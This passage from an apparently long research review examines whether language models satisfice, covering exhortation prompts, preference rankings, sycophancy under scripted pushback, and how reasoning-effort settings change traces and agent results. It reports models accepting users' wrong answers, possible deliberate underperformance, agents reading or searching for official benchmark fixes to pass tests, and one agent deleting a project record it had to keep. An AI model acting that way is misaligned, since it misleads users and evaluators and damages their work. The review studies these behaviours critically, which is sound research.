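| Success funds something harmful, instead of nothing | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

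These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the pairs in the comparison of preferred outcomes. If ties were as common with the exhortation, the work produced with it would have won about 35 percent of all pairs and lost about 11 percent.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same project, reports that urging models in a similar way did not improve their results on three tests with right answers: GPQA, the 2024 problems from the mathematics competition AIME, and the programming test LiveCodeBench. The post gives no scores, but concludes that models "do the best they can on those by default".

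One would expect this contrast if models satisfice mainly where quality is open-ended. Training can reward right answers directly, but it may reward a competent essay even if the model could write a better one.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose these four writing tasks because exhortation worked on them, so other kinds of writing might respond less. Right-or-wrong scoring is also less sensitive than comparing two texts side by side. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one counts for more than 3 percentage points, and a clearer solution with the same answer gets no extra credit.

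A model that doesn't improve when told to try harder may still be able to give a better answer. Jayarao and colleagues, for example, found that turning reasoning on made the small model they tested more accurate. Changing a model's built-in effort setting may be a better way to make it do more work on a problem than asking it to try harder.

### Rewards that a model says it wants

People usually work harder for something they want. To measure models' preferences, Zhou and Ackerman had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people or animals, or enacting different policies. They used the choices to rank the outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices they had set aside for testing.

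The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's work won a competition. One prompt, for example, asked for an essay arguing for bike lanes and said that the sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if the essay won. The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked in the top third than for those in the bottom third.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. A larger gap between the two outcomes didn't reliably make a difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models hadn't reached their limit either, because the exhortation could still improve their work. And they evidently took in what the sponsor would fund, since they wrote worse when it was something like research into bioweapons. (That drop may be deliberate underperformance, or a mild form of refusal.)

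A model's preferences seem to affect its advice much more than the quality of its work. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* whether five leading models would favor the organizations they ranked highest. The models' advice on where to donate followed their rankings almost perfectly. But when a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for one of these organizations, two models were slightly more accurate for the ones they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent. Longer tasks that required using a computer showed no significant effect, although there were too few trials to detect a small one.

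Persistence may be an exception. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times they tried before giving up. All the models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient. In that condition, 68 percent of Gemini's runs were still going when the researchers stopped them, after about 149 attempts each.

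This experiment used newer models and, unlike most of the others, measured work separately from quality. It is the best evidence here that an outcome can change how much work a model does. But repeating a failed transfer 149 times is not careful work, and a model might also stop sooner because a recipient seems questionable. The result doesn't show that the same model would write a better essay for a recipient it favored.

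### Better writing or just longer writing?

The exhortation might have worked as an instruction about style rather than by motivating the models. The "world-class" prompt supports this explanation, since it improved the writing without asking for more effort or offering anything in return. Even if the effect wasn't motivation, the ordinary essay could still count as satisficing, because the working definition doesn't depend on why a new request gets a better answer.

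More importantly, it is unclear whether the exhorted work was really better. Exhortation lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and incident reports by 66. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, even in the comparison of preferred outcomes, where the prompts hardly affected length. Longer texts may contain more of value, or the judges may simply favor length. The exhorted texts also used rarer words, which could impress a judge without helping a reader.

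To check whether length alone explained the results, Zhou and Ackerman had a fourth model compare specific qualities of the texts and adjusted for word count. Essays written with exhortation still had deeper arguments, and incident reports written with it had more concrete plans for preventing a repeat. Length is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but the fourth model could share the other judges' preferences, and no people judged the texts.

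Judges don't always give longer answers higher scores. In the experiment by Nahum and colleagues, threatening a loss of money made answers longer but lowered their scores.

The translations are the most convincing case, because a translator has little room to add material. The exhortation made them more fluent and more clearly structured without making them notably longer. But it helped translations less than the other tasks, with a clear improvement in only four of the seven models. Some of its larger effect on the other tasks may therefore have come from longer answers.

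## Experiments that make the question harder

Satisficing theory predicts more shortcuts on harder questions, but a model could also make more errors because it can't solve them. To tell these causes apart, an experiment has to raise the difficulty and also measure what each model can solve.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They studied sycophancy, and the shortcut they measured was accepting a wrong answer because the user insists on it. This resembles acquiescence in surveys, since agreeing usually takes less work than checking.

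### Counting the clues needed to refute an answer

Yang and colleagues had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, answer 200 questions with reasoning turned off. After each first reply, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times. If the question had a right answer, the pushed one was wrong. They counted a model as adopting the pushed answer if its last reply endorsed it and its first reply had not. Two other models labeled the replies. In a sample of 120 replies on which those two agreed, the majority of three human annotators gave the same label to 118.

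Verification cost is the work it takes to check whether a proposed answer is right. For logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues measured it as the smallest number of clues that together rule the answer out. Here is a simplified puzzle in the same style. A Dane, a Swede and a Norwegian live in three houses in a row, and the clues include these:

1. The Swede lives in the white house.
2. The dog lives immediately to the right of the white house.
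3. The Dane lives somewhere to the left of the Swede.

If the user insists that the Swede's house is red, clue 1 is enough to refute it, so the verification cost is 1. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, the model needs all three clues to refute it, because the first two put the dog to the Swede's right and the third puts the Dane to the Swede's left. Any two clues would leave the claim possible, so the verification cost is 3.

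The experiment used twelve pairs of questions like these. Both questions in a pair came with the same list of clues. One clue was enough to refute the wrong answer to the shallow question, while the deep question required 4, 8, 12 or 16. Software confirmed that no smaller set of clues would work.

| Type of question | Example of a pushed answer | Work needed to refute it | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
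| Plain facts | The capital of France is Lyon | Recall one fact | 1.3% |
| Shallow puzzles | The Swede's house is red | Find one clue | 6.4% |
| Systems of equations | A full set of wrong values | Try the values in one equation | 6.4% |
| Deep puzzles | The Dane owns the dog | Combine 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantities | A galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | No check possible | 8.0% |
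| Contested policies | Abortion should be legal in nearly all cases | No check possible | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath is better tonight than a slow walk | No check possible | 77.0% |

All eight models adopted wrong answers more often on the deep questions than on the shallow ones, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. When refuting the wrong answer took 12 or 16 clues, the adoption rate rose to 48.0 percent. Part of this increase may come from puzzle size, because the puzzles where refutation took the most clues also had the most houses and clues overall.

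A deep question is also harder to answer, so the pairs alone can't show whether solving or checking is the obstacle. The equations help separate the two, because solving eight equations with eight unknowns takes a lot of work, but checking a proposed solution can take one line. In one of the smaller systems, the first equation was 5x + y + 3z + 5w = −5. The user's values, x = 2, y = −7, z = 4 and w = −3, make the left side 0, so they must be wrong.

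With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of the systems, but it endorsed the user's values in only 1.2 percent of its final replies. Pooled over all eight models, the adoption rate was about the same as on shallow puzzles. This suggests that a model can often avoid adopting a wrong answer even when it can't find the right one, provided that the wrong answer is easy to check. Models that didn't adopt the wrong answer often checked it in their visible reply, by quoting the conflicting clue or trying the values.

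However, GPT-5.6-Luna was less steady than its final replies suggest. It endorsed the user's values at some point in 27.6 percent of the conversations about equations, then usually withdrew the endorsement. Across the eight models, when a model withdrew an endorsement on a question with a known answer, it returned to the right answer only 23 percent of the time.

### Inability or giving up?

Each model had 13 conversations about every question, each with a different style of pressure. The pressure always came after the first reply, so Yang and colleagues could use the first replies in the other 12 conversations to estimate whether the model could solve the question. They classed a question as solvable for a model if at least 80 percent of those replies were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20 percent were.

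When a model couldn't solve a deep puzzle, it adopted the user's answer in 35.5 percent of conversations (114 of 321), compared with 3.5 percent (11 of 310) when it could. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 13 of 24 conversations about puzzles it couldn't solve and 1 of 80 about puzzles it could.

If models often agreed with the user just to avoid the work of defending a right answer, the 3.5 percent should have been much higher. Most concessions came from models that had no right answer to defend. But those models could still have said that they didn't know, so taking the user's answer looks like strong satisficing, with the user's insistence as the cue.

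The style of pressure hardly mattered. Across all types of question, plain repetition led to adoption in 15.0 percent of conversations, compared with 13.2 percent when the user added an emotional statement and 12.9 percent when the user added a fallacious argument, such as an appeal to popularity. In total, 84 percent of adoptions first appeared right after the user first applied pressure.

### What maximum reasoning changes

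Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning at its maximum. Before any pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 solved every deep puzzle it replied to, up from 69.9 percent, and GPT-5.6-Luna solved 98.1 percent, up from 24.4. The models had previously adopted wrong answers on deep puzzles at rates of 19.2 and 12.5 percent, respectively. With maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer in any of the 1,196 usable conversations about puzzles and equations.

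The improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 is probably smaller than it looks. On 14 questions, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, some of its replies ran past the limit of 64,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues left those replies out. Among the deep-puzzle conversations they could compare at both settings, adoption fell by 7.8 percentage points.

It is unclear whether this reflects less satisficing or more ability. By the working definition, the fast replies had a recoverable shortfall, but the models hadn't chosen to stop early, because the researchers had turned reasoning off. The result shows that the puzzles were within the models' ability, but not whether the models would do that much work if they set the length of the trace themselves.

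It also doesn't show what the extra reasoning did once the user objected. A model might have checked the user's answer against the clues, or it might have kept a solution it had already worked out. Turning reasoning on only after the first reply would help distinguish these possibilities.

Maximum reasoning had mixed effects when there was no answer to check. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's personal choice in 25.2 percent of conversations, down from 44.2 percent, while GPT-5.6-Luna barely changed, from 91.0 to 89.6 percent. These figures provide little evidence about satisficing, because endorsing a personal choice, such as a warm bath over a slow walk, is hardly a worse answer than the alternative.

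The unknowable quantities are a better test, because "nobody has established the number" is a good answer. With reasoning off, Gemini 3 Flash asserted the user's made-up figure in 35.6 percent of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never did. On contested policies, adoption ranged from 0.4 percent for Grok 4.3 to 51.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yang and colleagues plausibly attribute such gaps to how developers trained the models, but they didn't vary the training themselves.

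### Do harder questions get longer traces?

When a model sets the length of its reasoning trace, satisficing might show up as too little reasoning on hard questions. To test for this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' errors. One candidate is the time people take to answer.

De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of task and reached 0.97 across seven types. Critics replied that the same problems can be hard for two systems that solve them differently, and that reasoning models also write long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2.

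*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, May 2026) tested whether this match depends on the effort setting. Two GPT-OSS models did six kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about cause and effect, at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human times across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting. Within individual tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 but hardly changed with effort. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models also wrote more for the harder kind of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two.

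Hu and Wang conclude that the setting sets a maximum trace length, while training determines how a model divides its tokens among questions. Their evidence is weak because the setting barely changed trace length and made practically no difference on arithmetic. If a model writes nearly the same amount at all three settings, the match with human times can't change much either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with obscure facts, however, the setting changed trace length far more.

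A model can write more on harder problems and still use the extra text badly. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of colored grids. People's successful attempts typically took about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful traces were about 21 percent shorter than their failed ones.

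Some people evidently gave up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, while the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed traces contained more phrases like "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length. People and models differed in a similar way on questions about intuitive judgments, but in a third task, on relations between things, the result depended on the method of analysis. Wang had only one attempt per model at each problem, so it is unclear whether the same model would have done better by stopping sooner. Still, the models' failures look more like the persistence of the models that kept working on unanswerable questions than the haste of a bored respondent.

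### Models differ in where they spend their tokens

Several tests suggest that models generally write more on harder problems. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, reports that token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model. In *m2sv* (2026), models matched street photographs to maps. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on examples that took people longer, but small models with extra training on the task wrote about the same amount on every example. The training had also made the small models more accurate, so constant length isn't a reliable sign of poor work.

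The contrast between models is clearest in a test from November 2026. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, built 125 spatial puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen, such as moving a sofa around a corner. They ranked the puzzles by how often ten models failed them, then compared how much each model reasoned on the hardest and easiest quarters at medium effort (or high, for a model without a medium setting):

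| Model | Puzzles solved | Reasoning on the hardest quarter relative to the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 1.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.5% | 2.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.1% | 1.07 times at most |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.7% | 1.07 times at most |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 1.07 times at most |

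The stronger models differed from the weaker ones by roughly doubling their reasoning on the hardest puzzles. They didn't reason more overall. GPT-6 Astra averaged 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and solved only 32.0 percent of the puzzles.

The weaker models' traces may stay flat because the models satisfice, doing a standard amount of work whatever the question needs, or because they don't recognize that a puzzle is hard. Even in the three strongest models, misreading the screen caused 57.1 percent of the failures that Ding and colleagues analyzed, and a model that misreads a hard puzzle may mistake it for an easy one.

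A problem's familiarity can also affect trace length. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes a small model that learned to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search. Its traces tended to be longer when the search required more steps on mazes from the generator used in training, but this relationship disappeared on mazes from a very different generator. Trace length in larger models may therefore partly reflect how closely a question resembles the training data.

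Ding and colleagues also examined long traces from 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models. In 68 percent, the mistaken belief that decided the outcome appeared within the first two steps. The model questioned that belief at least once in 89.4 percent of the attempts, but abandoned it in only 7.5 percent. In 74 percent, the model reported something that wasn't on the screen and seemed to support its belief.

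These figures exaggerate how rarely reasoning corrects a mistake, because the sample includes only failures. A model that notices its error in time will often solve the puzzle, and that attempt is then left out. Another model also did the labeling, although one of the researchers agreed with 92 percent of the labels in a sample of 50. The failures resemble weak satisficing in that the model keeps the first interpretation that seems acceptable, but it still reasons at great length.

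### Reasoning that shrinks on the hardest problems

The best-known evidence that models give up on hard problems is now mostly of historical interest. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models of the time, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need at least 255.

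As the puzzles got larger, the models at first reasoned for longer. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed to almost zero, they began to reason less, although most were far below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a basic limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models may have been avoiding a tedious list, and quoted one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Some of the models' other failures were on a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, at sizes that had no solution.

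If Lawsen's explanation is right, the models were satisficing, because they could have continued but stopped. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river puzzles and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and defended the rest. They pointed out that in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move came at around move 40. Shortening the answer would explain why a model stopped, but not why it made an illegal move first. The models also failed river puzzles that needed only 11 moves, and avoiding long answers can't explain those failures.

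The program doesn't settle the dispute, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have memorized the code. But Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the solution method didn't help them carry it out. Together, the results suggest that the models knew the method but lacked the ability to follow it reliably for hundreds of moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on two of the puzzles, describes the shorter traces as a sign that the models implicitly recognized that they couldn't finish. Token counts can't confirm this, because a model might also write less if it mistakes the puzzle for a simpler one. But in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which used similar puzzles, traces on the hardest versions sometimes grew longer while remaining wrong, or broke down into repetition.

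Some newer models may also give up sooner on very hard problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models on 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. Some leading models wrote less in failed attempts as the problems got harder. But in all seven models they compared, failed attempts were still longer on average than successful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 39,900 tokens when it failed and 18,400 when it succeeded, though its successes were more often on the easier problems.

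Giving up on a problem it can't solve may not lower a model's accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared answers of different lengths to the same questions and found that length hardly affected accuracy on questions that a model nearly always or almost never got right. Length did matter on questions that the model solved some of the time. On those, accuracy was highest when answers were as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter, and it fell as answers got shorter or longer than that. These are the questions on which a short trace is most likely to indicate satisficing.

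## Experiments that raise the reasoning effort setting

When a model controls how long it reasons, a short trace may only mean that the question was easy. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by giving the same model the same task several times and changing only the effort setting. If the answers improve at a higher setting, the model was capable of better answers than it gave at the lower one, as the working definition of satisficing requires.

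Many of these experiments use agents, which are models that work in steps by running commands and reading the results. For an agent, the setting affects not just the length of the trace but also how much it plans, how often it uses its tools and when it stops.

Developers also build the setting in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, note that Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the trace, while Kimi K3's developer penalized the model during training for exceeding a token budget. "High" therefore means different things in different models, and neither method guarantees that a higher setting gives better results.

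A poor answer at low effort is an unusual kind of satisficing, because the user asked for less work by choosing that setting. How a model uses extra effort is more revealing.

### Gains, losses and luck

The October 2026 experiment by Sun and colleagues is the broadest of its kind. They tested eight models on 30 AIME mathematics problems, the GPQA Diamond science questions and two sets of agent tasks. One set was Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands. The other was 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs real software. The models had several attempts at each AIME and GPQA question, but only one attempt per effort setting at each agent task.

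Higher effort usually solved more. GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy on AIME rose from 75.7 percent at low effort to 96.7 percent at extra high, so its low-effort answers had a recoverable shortfall of 21 points. (Extra high is the second-highest setting for this model. The highest was too expensive to test.)

Every model solved at least one Terminal-Bench task at its lowest tested effort setting but failed it at its highest. When GPT-5.6-Sol went from high to extra high, it solved five more tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high.

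Losses like these can occur by chance, so they don't show that raising the effort setting did any harm. Suppose a model solves each task 80 percent of the time at both settings. The chance that it succeeds at the lower setting and fails at the higher one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Across 89 such tasks, we would expect about 14 losses and 14 gains by chance alone.

To check for this, Sun and colleagues used published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer programming tasks with four attempts at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. But luck can also produce such losses. If a model solves a task 30 percent of the time at both settings, the chance of at least one success at the lower setting and none at the higher is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 18 percent. Sun and colleagues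 concluded that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance.

The gains from higher effort are harder to attribute to luck when both conditions allow two tries. On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 2.8 percent with two tries at low effort and 57.1 percent when the second try was at extra high effort instead. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the figures were 59.6 and 76.8 percent.

### More spending and more checking

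On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were smaller. GPT-5.6-Sol's average cost for such tasks on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it took about twice as many steps. In these results, the effort setting works more like a multiplier, even on easy tasks, than like the ceiling Hu and Wang described, which would leave those tasks cheap.

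An agent may have to do more work to confirm that a repair it has just written is correct, so that work is wasteful only in hindsight. Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. In one comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna took 21.5 steps per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost more than four times as much without reasoning.

Much of the added work was checking. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the agents' actions on 30 tasks from each agent benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at the highest setting than at the lowest, whether they solved the task at both settings or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's own checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per task on tasks it solved at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

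Sun and colleagues point out that this extra checking doesn't necessarily change the result. However, they compared only tasks where the result stayed the same, so their comparison couldn't have shown a benefit. Any benefit would appear in tasks that a model failed at low effort and solved at high effort.

Individual cases show how checking can fail. On one task, GPT-5.6-Sol reported at its highest setting that its output met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it didn't. On another, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote a project's history, deleting a record it had to preserve. Each model passed the same task at lower effort. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, it can repeat the misunderstanding each time it checks its work.

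### Tasks where higher effort removes shortcuts

The clearest improvements come from tasks in which a model knows what to do but sometimes skips a step or gets one wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model has to answer each variant correctly four times out of four, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

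At both low and high effort, the models nearly always got at least one of the sixteen right. Effort made much more difference to whether they got all sixteen right. Gemini 4 Carbon did so in 63.1 percent of the groups at low effort and 80.5 percent at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3 to 67.6 percent.

This looks like satisficing at low effort, since the models could evidently do most of these tasks, but the extra effort may have prevented only an occasional slip, because the scoring magnifies small differences in accuracy. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would pass 61 percent of the groups (0.97¹⁶), and one that was right 99 percent of the time would pass 85 percent.

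The improvement came mostly on tasks that involve following a procedure, such as sorting a list or editing a string of letters. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass rate on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1 percent at low effort to 97.5 percent at high effort, but on visual tasks it rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent.

Low reasoning effort was often enough to get most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0 percent of all groups with no reasoning tokens and 44.7 percent at high effort, and low effort achieved 78 percent of that gain. Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at extra high, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model overall, lost more than 18 points at low effort.

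Some shortcuts persisted even at the highest settings Kelly and colleagues used. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose key condition had been changed.

Effort can also affect how ambitious a solution is. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve the way an AI model learns. At the lowest effort setting, 8.0 percent of their submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, while the rest adjusted things like training budgets, logging and optimization settings. At the highest setting, 64.0 percent changed the algorithm, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

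This is probably the closest match to Simon's idea in these experiments. The low-effort agents made a modest change and stopped, although the same models could attempt something better. *AI4AI-Bench* attributes the higher scores to more agents attempting the changes that work, not to better execution. The median cost of exploring a task also rose from $1.69 to $34.60, so some users might reasonably prefer the modest change.

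### Explanations that leave out less

A model can also take a shortcut when explaining a decision, by naming plausible factors instead of the ones that mattered. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested this on 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 details such as age, financial goals and assets. For each client, GPT-5.4 chose one of 13 financial advisors and listed three details as the most influential in its choice.

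To find out which details really mattered, they kept one detail, replaced the other 17 with "unknown", and had the model choose again three times. If it picked the original advisor in two of the three trials, the detail scored 2/3. An explanation had omitted an important factor if any unnamed detail scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones. In a second task, GPT-5.4 rated how risky a prompt was and named the main risk factors. The share of explanations with an omission fell steadily in both tasks:

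| Reasoning effort | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% |
| Low | 60% | 12% |
| Medium | 48% | 9% |
| High | 40% | 3% |

The difference between the tasks partly reflects how many factors were available. A client profile had 15 unnamed details, and the best of 15 can easily beat the weakest of three by luck, especially with only three trials each. A prompt contained only three or four risk factors, so usually at most one was left to omit.

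The decline within each task is more informative. The model may have selected its reasons more carefully, but its decisions may also have become more stable, which would make lucky scores less likely. Its ranking of the three named factors didn't steadily improve. Naming the right factors doesn't show how much work went into the decision, but it is evidence against the idea that more reasoning only makes explanations sound better.

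### Tasks where higher effort changes little

Extra reasoning can't make up for information that the model has failed to take in. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual questions. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra high effort multiplied the cost per question by nearly a hundred, but right answers rose only from two to nine (2.4 to 10.6 percent). Claude Fable 5 did no better when its cost per question rose to 31 times as much. According to the paper, the models had enough reasoning steps but didn't extract the right evidence from the images.

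The effect can even differ between similar questions. *CaveBench* (2026) asked models to work out what was happening inside physical apparatus from pictures. On the same 200 questions, accuracy rose from 59.5 percent at low effort to 74.0 percent at high effort for a model called Sol, but fell from 15.5 to 8.0 percent for a Gemini model. Sol improved from 40 to 100 percent on driven pendulums but fell from 70 to 50 percent on a test of stress in a transparent material. Each type had ten cases, so the fall amounts to two cases. *CaveBench* suggests that more effort can lead a model to attend to more details of an image, which it may then misread.

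In *MMR-Life*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat older models on reasoning about everyday photographs. Larger reasoning budgets improved performance on analogies, but not on questions that required finding a general pattern. Missing knowledge similarly limits the gains from more reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that on obscure facts, higher effort mostly changed whether models answered at all.

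A flat score can also mean that there was nothing left to improve. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rebuilt two pieces of software at five effort levels, and the score for each was the same at every level. On one, the cost rose from $1.00 at low effort to $4.37 at extra high. The researchers had chosen the other because it seemed to leave room for improvement, with 29 of 31 operations working. Faults in their checking program had caused the two failures, and after they fixed it, every level scored 31 out of 31.

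*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that raising reasoning effort beyond a moderate setting brought sharply diminishing returns in every model family it covered. The maximum setting sometimes lowered accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 didn't always succeed more often when it reasoned more.

### Deadlines and truncated traces

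High effort is a disadvantage when time is short. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) had two GPT-OSS models answer each question at low or medium effort and recorded the length of the trace. They then cut off a high-effort trace for the same question at that length and made the model answer immediately. The lower setting was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points.

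To test whether lower effort produces better reasoning per token, Carlon and colleagues also stopped both settings at a fixed limit of 512 tokens. Most of the lower setting's advantage came from questions on which it had finished and the higher setting hadn't. When neither had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had time to finish.

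A high-effort model can therefore give a worse answer at a deadline without satisficing, because the experimenter stopped it.

A related test with Qwen3-14B used unfinished traces that were leading to wrong answers. When made to answer immediately, the model reached the correct answer in 20.0 to 30.1 percent of these cases, depending on the conditions. When allowed to continue at length, it did so in 26.5 to 38.2 percent. Longer reasoning corrected some early mistakes but left most in place.

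Truncation may also explain why OpenAI's o3, an older model, scored lower with more reasoning effort on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of questions. The hardest, HiToM, has stories in which people move objects and may deceive each other. Its questions can nest beliefs four deep, such as where Ethan thinks Olivia thinks Jayden thinks Emma thinks the pumpkin is. On this set, o3's score fell from 83.8 percent at its lowest effort to 69.3 percent at its highest. On the two easier sets, effort made hardly any difference.

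Gong and colleagues concluded that long deliberation harms social reasoning, but they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. That is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered between about 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Many of those errors may have occurred because the model reached the limit before giving an answer. If the same limit applied to o3, it would have cut off more answers at high effort.

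Another of their results fits this explanation. When they stopped the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent. Further reasoning might have led the model to wrong answers, or the cutoff may simply have ensured that it always had enough tokens left to answer.

Reasoning models also showed signs of taking a shortcut on HiToM, which normally lists possible answers. They often tried to justify one of the listed answers instead of following the story. Removing the list raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9 to 69.1 percent, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning got slightly worse. The token limit complicates this result too, because a model that discusses a long list of options uses up its tokens sooner.

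### Higher effort can find new shortcuts

The best evidence that higher effort leads models to take shortcuts comes from the software repair tasks in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, which uses faults that programmers have already fixed, and the files it gives an agent can include the project history containing the official fix. GPT-5.6-Sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at extra high. The benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can write a fix itself, although a programmer who found the official one would probably use it too.

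Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1 percent of the tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at extra high. All eight models scored lower at their highest setting than they had with the history available. The benefit of effort also shrank in every model, as their published scores show:

| Model | Change from lowest to highest effort, history available | Change with history removed |
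|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +45.5 points | +9.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.0 | +18.2 |

"Lowest" here means the lowest setting with reasoning turned on. The average gain fell from about 26 points to 8. The figures for single models are rough because they come from one attempt at each of 44 tasks. The scoring also treats any solution that costs more than $5 as a failure, which could lower scores at the highest settings. Still, much of the apparent improvement in programming at high effort seems to have depended on access to existing fixes.

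In one of these repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol took a shortcut after it had already done the work. Without reasoning, it fixed a fault in a library catalog in 15 steps, for $0.19. At extra high effort, which took 27 steps and cost $1.00, it wrote its own repair, then found the official one, replaced its file with that version and confirmed that the two copies matched exactly. Copying the official fix therefore looks more like an attempt to make sure of passing the tests than a way to save work.

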